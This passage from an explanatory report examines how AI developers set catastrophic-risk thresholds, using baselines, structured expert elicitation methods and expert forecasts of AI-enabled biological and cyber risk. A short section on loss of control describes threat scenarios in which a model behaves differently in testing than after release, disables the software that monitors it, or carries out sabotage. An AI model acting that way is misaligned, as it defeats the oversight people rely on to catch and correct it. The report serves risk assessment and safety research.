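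The Forum also warns that information alone may not be enough for an attack, since an attacker needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. This is sensible because a model that crosses the threshold removes only one of several obstacles, and experts would still need to estimate how much the others hinder attackers.

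### Fixed and marginal baselines

Suppose experts agree that the group's hospital attack has a 10% chance of success with the tools of 2023, a 24% chance with a rival company's current model, and a 26% chance with the new model. The new model's uplift is then 16 percentage points compared with the 2023 tools, but 2 points compared with the rival's model. The company can truthfully publish either figure, though 16 points sounds alarming and 2 points sounds negligible.

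The 2023 baseline is *fixed*, meaning it stays the same however good other models become. The comparison with the rival's model uses a *marginal* baseline, which changes whenever someone releases a better model.

Marginal baselines allow risk creep, in which many small, acceptable steps add up to a large increase. Suppose companies will not release a model that raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Four models come out in turn, raising it from 10% to 14%, 18%, 22% and 26%. Each adds only 4 points, so every release is within the limit. With a baseline fixed at 10%, the second model would exceed the limit, because 18% is 8 points above it. The Frontier Model Forum calls a similar problem a "shifting goalpost" and notes that fixing the baseline to a particular year helps prevent it.

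Two companies can also each use the other's model to justify keeping their own available. If both offer a model that gives the group a 26% chance, each model's marginal uplift is zero, so each company can argue that withdrawing its own would make no difference. But if both withdrew, the chance would fall to 10%. A marginal estimate can also go out of date suddenly. If the rival in the first example withdraws its model, the new model's uplift jumps from 2 percentage points to 16, even though the new model hasn't changed.

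There is a good argument for marginal baselines. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what difference the release would make. If the rival's model remains available, holding back the new one lowers the chance of a successful attack only from 26% to 24%, and everyone else loses the new model's benefits. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in the introduction to its policy. The company used to promise to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now considers the risk from all developers together, and worries that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development.

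Companies can use both kinds of baseline at different stages. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a 2023 baseline, but the company may consider marginal risk when it decides what to do about a model. OpenAI's High biological threshold has a 2021 baseline, but the company can relax its safeguards after a rival's release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. A company might therefore release a model that experts found adds 16 points over the earlier baseline, because it adds only 2 over rivals' models.

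Fixed baselines become harder to imagine as time passes. A virologist in 2026, for example, may struggle to remember what a novice could find out in 2021. Using a fixed baseline also means counting every other change in the world as an effect of the model. Suppose better public hacking tools, with no AI in them, have raised the group's chance from 10% to 15% since 2023. A comparison with the 2023 baseline would wrongly include those 5 percentage points in the model's effect. The Forum thinks a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long run.

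Meta's baseline avoids this second problem. In deciding which outcomes to cover, Meta asks what attackers could achieve with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. In the example, this baseline is 15%, so the new model's uplift is 11 percentage points. But experts have to imagine the present without general-purpose AI, which will get harder as AI becomes part of search engines and ordinary software.

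No single baseline is right for every decision. An easy solution is to ask experts for the chance of success under each set of conditions and publish all the answers, rather than only the difference between two of them. Readers could then calculate the uplift from whichever baseline they thought relevant, and a company would find it harder to pick a flattering one.

### When the model is the attacker

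Reference scenarios work best for misuse, where a person has a plan and the model may help. They are harder to write for loss of control, where the AI system resists its operators. These scenarios have no human attacker whose chances of success experts could compare with and without the model, and experts have no past cases to draw on.

Meta's scenarios describe how control would fail, not what would happen afterwards. They concentrate on losing the ability to understand a system before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in use. In one scenario, a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour after release. In another, the model disables the software that monitors it. Researchers can test models for the abilities involved, such as the ability to tell that they are being evaluated.

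However, Meta assumes that such a failure would eventually lead to catastrophe. That may be prudent, but it means the experts don't estimate how likely the failure is to lead to catastrophe, which is one of the hardest judgements to make. Meta's definition also counts control as lost only if humans cannot feasibly regain it, so an expert who thinks operators would usually notice the failure and recover can only say so by disputing that control is lost at all.

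Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems (those with goals their developers did not intend) describes AI that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Experts must therefore estimate how much the sabotage would raise the odds of a catastrophe, but Anthropic specifies neither the starting odds nor how large the increase must be.

Companies can be more precise about AI that speeds up AI research, because they can measure progress. Anthropic's threshold includes the rate of progress doubling, if AI's own contributions could plausibly explain the doubling. In its example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, a gain of $9 \times 9 = 81$ times. OpenAI's Critical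 level requires developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

A model that tripled the pace of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, unless OpenAI also judged it to be a "superhuman" research scientist, which is the other way to reach Critical. OpenAI can look up its baseline, which is how fast it progressed in 2024, but Anthropic must also estimate how fast progress would be today without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe.

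### Harms that fit no scenario

Many small harms can do as much damage as one catastrophe. If criminals used a model to commit 1,000 frauds costing $5 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but each fraud would be far below the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's governance framework. Meta includes large-scale scams among its catastrophic outcomes, but its High level requires a substantial contribution to at least one threat scenario. A model that helped a little with ten scenarios might stay below High. Meta combines its assessments across scenarios but does not explain how small contributions would add up.

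Whether a framework covers persuasion depends heavily on how the developer defines harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. According to Fortune, the company planned to rely on its terms of service and on monitoring for misuse. thezvi was unconvinced, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI still had a responsibility even if society also needed to respond. Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. OpenAI's governance framework now covers manipulation too, but the company calls its approach exploratory and describes no capability tiers for it. The companies drew the boundaries in different places, and it is unlikely that the danger itself changed so much in those months.

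Other harms are missing because nobody has thought of them. Meta admits that it cannot anticipate every threat scenario, but its Critical level covers new catastrophic risks that it cannot measure or limit with current methods. This gives experts some way to raise a danger that is not on the list. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI promised to search continuously for "unknown-unknowns". Such a search can add scenarios, but experts who judge only the existing ones will leave the missing risks out of their estimates.

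Even when everyone recognises a scenario, a threshold's wording can also leave unclear which cases it covers. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the High cybersecurity threshold requires "automating" attacks, when a model might first make human hackers far more effective. OpenAI's text can be read more broadly, since a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks, "including by" automating attacks, which suggests that there are other ways to qualify. But experts should not have to guess which reading OpenAI intended, especially since the answer would decide whether a model reaches High if it greatly helps human hackers but is poor at hacking on its own.

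### How a vivid scenario can bias an estimate

Detail makes a scenario easier to judge, but it can also make the scenario seem more likely than it is. Suppose the hospital attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked. Every step sounds likely, but the whole plan would succeed only about 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

Details about people can mislead in a similar way. The scenario becomes more believable if the group's leader is a technician whom the hospital recently dismissed. But an attack by a group led by such a technician cannot be more likely than an attack by a group led by anyone, because the first is one case of the second. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge the more detailed scenario to be more likely.

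A vivid scenario can also lead experts to underestimate the total risk. Suppose there are ten independent ways to attack the hospital, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is nearly 10%. An expert who has spent a day studying one of these routes may correctly put its chance of success at 1%, and the company may then mistake her answer for the risk of a successful attack by any route.

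The baseline scenario, without the model, needs as much care as the scenario with it. If a company describes in detail how its model would help attackers, but writes only "without the model" for the baseline, experts may forget how resourceful attackers already are and overestimate the uplift. Experts could estimate the baseline first, from an equally detailed description. Good elicitation protocols can reduce such biases, but whoever writes the scenario still chooses which events the experts consider.

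### What the companies have published

Outsiders cannot check for these problems because none of these developers appears to have published the full scenario descriptions and instructions it gave its experts. Meta publishes short scenarios without their detailed steps or the full list of capabilities each requires. OpenAI says it develops risk scenarios and threat models, and it publishes the resulting thresholds and some examples. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and share them with policymakers.

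Developers need to keep the steps of a biological attack secret, but they have little reason to withhold the attackers' assumed budget, the deadline, the baseline or the number of deaths. Anthropic has already published a budget, a scale of harm and a baseline for its novel-weapons threshold, and adding a time limit seems unlikely to help a terrorist.

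## How can expert judgements be collected so that others can check them?

*Structured expert elicitation* uses a fixed protocol for choosing experts, asking them questions, giving feedback, combining their answers and keeping records. Without such a protocol, a company could ask a few friendly scientists for estimates and keep no notes, even if it had described the scenario completely. Ecologists, earthquake scientists and food-safety agencies use these protocols because they often have to make decisions before good data exist, and AI researchers have begun to adopt them.

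### From a question to an estimate

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives instructions for conservation scientists. IDEA stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". A company could follow the instructions almost line by line for the previous section's example of five people who have a year to shut down a hospital chain's computers.

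The recommended panel is 10 to 20 people, although groups gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12. Publications and reputation help an organiser find candidates but predict very poorly who will give good estimates. The main requirement is therefore that each person understands the questions. The organiser then looks for variety in background and specialism. Anthropic and the Seoul commitments instead ask for "trusted" advisers.

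The question has to specify the time, place and units, and it should ask for a frequency where possible. For example, a developer could ask, "Out of 1,000 groups like this one, how many would succeed within the year?" Experts would answer once for groups with the model and once for groups with only the baseline tools. At least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, should check the draft question for ambiguity.

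Deciding what the experts should read first is harder. They need the same scenario and, if they are judging a particular model, the same test results. But people's estimates tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Hemming and colleagues therefore hold back background data until after the first round of estimates. For an AI model, a sensible compromise would be to hand out the test results at the start and hold back other people's risk estimates.

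Each expert then answers privately, in four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest numbers?

The best guess comes third so that experts think about the extremes before they settle on a single number. The confidence level given in the fourth step lets the organiser make the ranges comparable. If an expert gives a low of 10, a high of 60 and a best guess of 20 with 60% confidence, the organiser stretches her range to a standard 80% by multiplying the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes $20 - 10 \times 80/60 \approx 7$ and the upper end $20 + 40 \times 80/60 \approx 73$.

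Next, everyone sees a graph of all the estimates under code names, along with the experts' comments. A facilitator asks what could make the true number much higher or lower. The experts discuss this to share evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way, but they do not have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate.

The discussion can change the group's estimate a great deal. When one panel estimated the density of starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, and the remaining guess was so high that the average came to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) report a similar pattern from a larger case study in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements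 using the IDEA protocol*. Pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved both.

When experts write down their reasons, other people can check their estimates. Suppose an expert writes that only 1 in 1,000 groups would succeed because hospitals keep offline backups. A reader who knows that this hospital chain doesn't keep any can challenge the estimate, which she couldn't do with the number alone.

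Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the elicitation takes another two to six weeks. A process this long is easier to fit into an annual review of a framework than into the last weeks before a release.

### Three experts, three answers

Someone still has to combine the estimates. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is

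$$\frac{0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.1}{3} \approx 0.034,$$

or about 3.4%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and takes the cube root, is

$$\sqrt[3]{0.0001 \times 0.001 \times 0.1} \approx 0.002,$$

or about 0.2%. The median, the middle answer, is 0.1%. If the company's tolerance is 1%, the model fails under the arithmetic mean and passes under the other two. A company that chooses the method after seeing the estimates can therefore choose the result.

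The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert's estimate. It would have doubled if she had said 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 10, but would hardly have changed if the least worried expert had said 1 in a million. That lower estimate would have cut the geometric mean to less than a quarter of its value, and a single estimate of zero would have made it zero. Neither expert's change would have affected the median.

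The best way to combine the experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If exactly one of the three understands the danger and nobody can tell which, the arithmetic mean is right, because there is a one-in-three chance that the risk really is 1 in 10. If all three are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. The median protects against an expert who has misread the question, as it would have in the first round on the reef. For catastrophic risks, there is a decent case for paying most attention to the arithmetic mean, since the other two can hide a correct warning from one person. Whichever is used, someone still needs to find out what the worried expert knows, or thinks she knows.

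Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can also hide disagreement. Suppose one expert is sure that between 1 and 3 groups in 100 would succeed, and another is sure that between 97 and 99 would. Averaging the ends gives 49 to 51, a narrow range that both reject. Averaging their full probability distributions would preserve the disagreement. Users of IDEA usually average the ends because doing so is simple, but Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that this method performed poorly in large comparisons using a database of 73 expert studies.

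### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's method

The main protocols differ in how much they let experts influence each other. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) gives detailed instructions for three of them.

Experts complete each round of a Delphi survey in writing, so they don't have to travel or argue with more prominent colleagues. IDEA is a modified Delphi that includes a full discussion between rounds.

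The Sheffield method, or SHELF, relies most on discussion. Experts record private judgements and then meet in a workshop to agree on a single probability distribution. They need not share an opinion, because the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The agreed distribution takes everyone's arguments into account, but it may also reflect who spoke most confidently. EFSA lists conformity and dominant individuals among the known problems of group discussion.

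Cooke's classical model, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well.

| Protocol | How experts interact | How the answers are combined | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | In writing, over several rounds | Usually a mean or median of the last round | Experts cannot easily question each other |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Usually an equally weighted mean | One extreme answer can distort a small group's mean |
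| SHELF | Workshop | The group agrees on one distribution | Confident people may dominate |
| Cooke | Little or none required | Average weighted by test scores | Needs good test questions |

### How Cooke's method scores experts

The test consists of *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four bins, and if she judges her uncertainty well, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them.

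The *calibration score* measures how far her results depart from this pattern. Let $p_i$ be the expected share of answers in bin $i$, $s_i$ the actual share and $q$ the number of seed questions. The distance between the two patterns is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

and the calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2qD\right),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Roughly speaking, $C$ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a terrible one.

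An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke adds an *information score* that rewards narrow ones:

$$I = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_{ij}}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the share of the plausible range for question $j$ that lies in the expert's bin $i$. For quantities that span many orders of magnitude, the organiser measures the range on a logarithmic scale. An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times I$. If $C$ is below a chosen cut-off, the weight is zero, as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains.

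In this invented example, three experts answer 20 seed questions and the cut-off is 0.05:

| Expert | True answers in each bin | $C$ | $I$ | $C \times I$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 33% |
| Sharp | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 67% |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | below 0.001 | 0 |

The overconfident expert's ranges are the narrowest, but half of the true answers lie outside them, so he has no say.

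These weights could change the estimate of the yearly risk more than a hundredfold. If the sharp expert is the one who said 1 in 10, the weighted average is about 6.7%. If she said 1 in 10,000, the cautious expert said 1 in 1,000 and the overconfident one said 1 in 10, it is about 0.04%. A critic therefore needs to see the seed questions that determined the weights.

### Does weighting improve accuracy?

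The scores seem to reflect real differences in expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. On technical questions, the teachers did significantly better on both calibration and information. Hemming and colleagues report that in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, past performance on similar questions helped identify the most valuable experts.

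Whether weighting by such scores beats a simple average is more controversial. Cooke and Goossens compared the two over 45 studies, and Cooke's weights generally did well. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that the comparison favoured those weights in two ways. It judged each method by calibration multiplied by information, the same product that determines the weights. It also used the same seed questions that had set the weights, so it did not test how well they work on other questions.

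It is fairer to test the weights on new questions. In a computer simulation with eight experts and 20 seed questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that basic performance weights reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Users of Cooke's method often also tune the cut-off to maximise the combined estimate's score on the seed questions. In the simulation, this put almost all the weight on one or two experts and brought little or no improvement on new questions.

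The simulation supports modest weighting, at least when some experts are much worse than others, as they were by design here. Related seed questions also caused a problem, because an expert who is unlucky on one will probably be unlucky on several. In one setting with related questions, about a quarter of the well-calibrated experts got less than 0.05 on Cooke's standard score, when only about 5% should have.

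Equal weights avoid this risk, and critics such as Bolger and Rowe doubt that anyone can assign unequal weights reliably. Unequal weights also give an AI developer a respectable-looking way to disregard an inconvenient expert, especially if the developer writes the seed questions itself. A developer that uses them should at least publish the equally weighted result next to the weighted one.

### Advocates, evaluators and reviewers

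Earthquake scientists focus less on scoring experts than on keeping the experts' roles separate. In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake risk at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results, partly because their experts interpreted the limited evidence differently. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) then designed a process for such studies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, updated the process in 2018 in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

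A SSHAC study distinguishes several kinds of expert:

- Resource experts explain a dataset, including its flaws, without arguing for any conclusion.
- Proponents argue for a particular model or method and defend it against criticism.
- Evaluators question the proponents, decide which interpretations are technically defensible and give each a weight. They must explain these weights and their reasons for leaving anything out.
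- Peer reviewers follow the project from the start and check whether the evaluators considered all the relevant evidence and justified their decisions. They do not have to agree with the result.

An evaluator can act as a proponent for part of a workshop, but must tell everyone and then become impartial again. Level 3, the second-highest of four levels of effort, involves at least five evaluators, ideally five reviewers, and three workshops. The first workshop covers the data, proponents debate their models at the second, and the evaluators defend a draft at the third. US nuclear plant operators used Level 3 studies to reassess the earthquake risk at their sites after the Fukushima disaster, so the process is practical for large companies, though slow and expensive.

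In an AI study using the SSHAC process, one proponent might argue that a lack of hands-on laboratory skills is the main barrier to biological weapons, and another that models now teach those skills well enough. The evaluators would decide between these views and would have to give their reasons. In the companies' own procedures, the same adviser might both argue for one of the views and help decide between them.

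NRC also tries to stop experts from working towards a convenient answer. An operator may already have chosen a reactor design that can withstand a certain amount of shaking, which may tempt evaluators to find that the site will shake less than that. NRC therefore recommends not showing evaluators the absolute results midway through a project. An AI developer could avoid telling its panel which estimate would delay a release. If its risk tolerance is public, it could ask the panel about only one input, such as how much the model helps an attacker, and calculate the total risk separately.

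The sponsor pays for the study and owns the results, but once work begins it may change only the schedule or deliverables. The final report must contain enough detail for an outside reviewer to reproduce the analysis, and the study is complete only when the reviewers have signed a closure letter. The regulator can still reject it after that. An AI company could copy everything except this last step, which requires a regulator with the power to reject the study.

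### What food-safety regulators ask for

EFSA also divides the work among three groups. A working group defines the problem, a steering group chooses the questions, experts and method, and an elicitation group questions the experts. The steering group delivers a written protocol before the elicitation begins, so readers can later compare the plan with what happened. Afterwards, the elicitation group writes a report of the results, feedback for the experts and a technical report on the whole process.

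EFSA also has a sensible way to save experts' time. The working group's risk model may have dozens of uncertain inputs, so the steering group first makes a rough estimate of each and checks which ones most affect the result. Only those go to a full panel. In the first section's invented example of ten criminal groups, a company might find that the AI model's help to each group affects the result far more than the number of groups does, and have its experts focus on estimating that help.

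*Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) describes training in a semi-formal method that an existing EFSA working group can use for smaller jobs. This weakens the excuse that a proper elicitation is always too much work. EFSA (2018) also required uncertainty analysis in all its scientific assessments and called for full, transparent reporting of the methods and results.

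### Questions nobody can mark

Cooke's method depends on good seed questions, which are hard to find for harms that have never happened. An organiser could ask a biologist how many novices completed a laboratory procedure in an unpublished trial, or ask a security specialist how many hospitals suffered ransomware attacks last year. These questions cover parts of the problem, but someone could answer them correctly and still be unable to judge how likely an AI system is to escape human control. The answers to many plausible seed questions would also depend on the same trend in AI progress, which creates the problem of related questions found in the simulation.

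Waiting to see which expert was right doesn't help much with rare events. If the true yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 100, there is an 82% chance that none happens in 20 years. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 99.8%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore give us little reason to believe one expert over another, and AI models would have changed greatly by then.

Protocols cannot remove shared blind spots either. Twelve experts who trained in the same field and read the same papers may make the same mistake, and their agreement would make it look like knowledge. Discussion will not correct an assumption that none of them questions. NRC warns that there is "no quantitative test" to prove that a SSHAC study has captured the right range of interpretations, so it relies on a sound process and the reviewers' endorsement instead. Experts judging frontier AI risks also lack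 a record of past events comparable to the one earthquake scientists have.

A protocol can still show where an estimate came from and which assumptions it depends on. To check one, an outsider needs a record of the following:

- the exact questions and scenario, including the baseline and time period
- how the organiser chose the experts, with their fields, payment and conflicts of interest, and how many declined or dropped out
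- the evidence the experts saw, and when they saw it
- every expert's estimates and ranges from each round, under code names
- their reasons, including dissenting views and explanations for any changes
- the method of combining the estimates, chosen in advance, with the results under other common methods
- any seed questions, with their answers, the experts' scores and the resulting weights
- the reviewers' objections and the organiser's replies
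- the date, the model version if there was one, and what new evidence would reopen the question
- a note of anything withheld for security, and who has checked it

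## What have experts said when asked about AI risk in a structured way?

A few research groups have asked panels of experts structured questions about AI risk, mostly about biological weapons and cyberattacks. None appears to have published everything on that list, but they have published enough to show how much experts disagree and how some of their forecasts turned out.

### What better models would do to the risk of an epidemic

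The largest study on biological weapons comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better predictions. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Everyone estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI models had reached various capabilities, 13 in all.

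The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers problems that come up in virology experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The median expert on the panel put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. Under the first, frontier developers would keep their models' weights private and stop users from getting past the models' refusals. Under the second, the major economies would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

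This is close to what a developer needs to set a threshold. In the notation of the first section, the panel estimated $R(c, s)$ for several values of $c$ and $s$. For a company that tolerates a risk of 1% a year, the influenza capability would push the risk above the limit, and the safeguards would bring it back below. But no single company can put both safeguards in place. If a developer cited the 0.4% figure for its own model, it would be taking credit for its rivals' precautions and for laws that only governments can pass.

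*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that most of the experts had doctorates and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Some came from biosecurity think tanks or from workshops on AI and biosecurity, and people who choose to work on a danger may rate it higher than their colleagues do. The superforecasters gave similar answers, which makes this less of a worry.

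Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks a narrower question into parts. The report covers only viruses engineered by individuals or very small groups, and its model combines six estimates:

1. the number of people with a given level of training
2. the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share whom someone would catch or stop
4. the share who would try in a given year
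5. the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

In the main scenario, AI helps people plan attacks and raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%. Righetti counts some 20 million science graduates, so the higher share means two million more people with the skill. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

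Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This is decent agreement, but some of it may be anchoring because the reviewers were responding to an existing analysis. The review also isn't fully independent of the larger study, because Righetti worked on both and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the review.

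Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that the capability would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. However, the 12,000 deaths are a yearly average. In the model, about 99 years in 100 have no such epidemic, and an epidemic that does occur kills around 2.5 million people. OpenAI's definition covers the size of a harm, not its probability, so any of these epidemics would qualify, with or without AI.

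### From hacking puzzles to malware

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends training biological panels in calibration and drawing out their disagreements carefully, because they have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened, while cyber panels can use decades of records of software flaws and breaches. A small cyber study suggests that cyber panels need the same treatment, even though those records might be expected to make experts agree more.

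SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, piloted the method described in the first section, in which experts judge what a test score means for real-world risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which used a scenario in which criminals break into an S&P 500 company with targeted phishing emails and malware. The researchers divided the attack into six steps and asked the experts about only one, whether the criminals succeed in developing and deploying the malware. They told the experts that professional forecasters had already put the chance of this at 25% without help from an AI model.

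The experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, the set of cybersecurity tasks mentioned earlier. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest the model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success. They had 15 minutes per task to make a private estimate, discuss it briefly and revise it.

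On average, the experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they put it at 40% to 65%. These figures come from very few people. Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend. Two more left halfway, and the researchers excluded another two who had misread the question.

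The experts worked in two separate groups, and the five who remained gave these estimates for a task that took the fastest human team about four hours:

| Expert | Group | First estimate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but moved the groups apart, widening the gap between their averages from about 18 percentage points to 25. The researchers would have reported broad agreement on about 58% if they had run only group A, and near-perfect agreement on 33% if they had run only group B. A company that consults a single panel should therefore be careful about treating consensus as evidence.

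The two groups disagreed about what the test measures. Group A thought many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development involves many messy, connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles shows little. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more such puzzles won't help. They prefer studies that directly measure how much a model helps people with real malware development.

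Participants also asked how well the company defends itself, how long the criminals have, and how good they are at using AI models. Some wanted to know whether the model could solve a task every time or only once. The researchers had not specified these points in advance and noticed that experts were making slightly different assumptions. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

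SaferAI has since extended the method to whole attacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate every uncertain part of a risk model at five levels of AI capability. They use IDEA's four-step question and have much longer to answer. A model with 30 such parts would require 600 numbers from each expert in each round (30 parts × five levels × four answers).

According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, SaferAI's framework also uses AI models as simulated experts. These simulated experts could fill in a large risk model cheaply, but they were trained on much the same published material, so ten of them would not provide ten independent opinions.

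### Tests that models passed early, and help that didn't arrive

Most participants in the biological study expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared OpenAI's o3 model with teams of virologists and found that it had reached this level by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI models could probably also do a second thing on the list, which was to give strong long-form answers to questions about creating biological threats.

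The experts were wrong by five years or more, mostly because they misjudged AI capabilities. The best models were already close to the score in question when the experts answered, so up-to-date test results might have prevented much of the error. A virologist can know what a test score means for an attacker without knowing how well the latest model scores. Developers know the scores, so they are better placed to judge when a model will reach a threshold, while outside experts can concentrate on where the threshold should be.

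In the institute's next study, the forecasts were wrong in the other direction. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

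| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose median predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

Only about five people in the internet group and four in the AI group succeeded, so the actual results are uncertain too. Standard 95% intervals are roughly 2% to 15% for the internet group and 1% to 13% for the AI group. The 12% forecast for the internet group could therefore have been about right, but the 27% forecast for the AI group was clearly too high. Even the superforecasters overestimated how much AI would help.

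The virologists, who know this work best, made the highest forecasts, possibly because experienced people forget how hard a task is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the types of forecaster. This single trial is a good reason to include both virologists and superforecasters, but a weak one for replacing the virologists.

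Models got better at answering questions about laboratory work sooner than experts expected, but in mid-2025 they helped beginners less with hands-on laboratory work than experts had predicted. A threshold based on a written test could therefore be reached long before a model is much use to a novice. That may be fine for an early warning, but a developer shouldn't attach a risk estimate to the threshold without evidence from practical work.

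### What the early arrival did to the risk estimate

The first panel estimated that a model that matched the best virology team would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel after o3 had matched such a team, but the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though their question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

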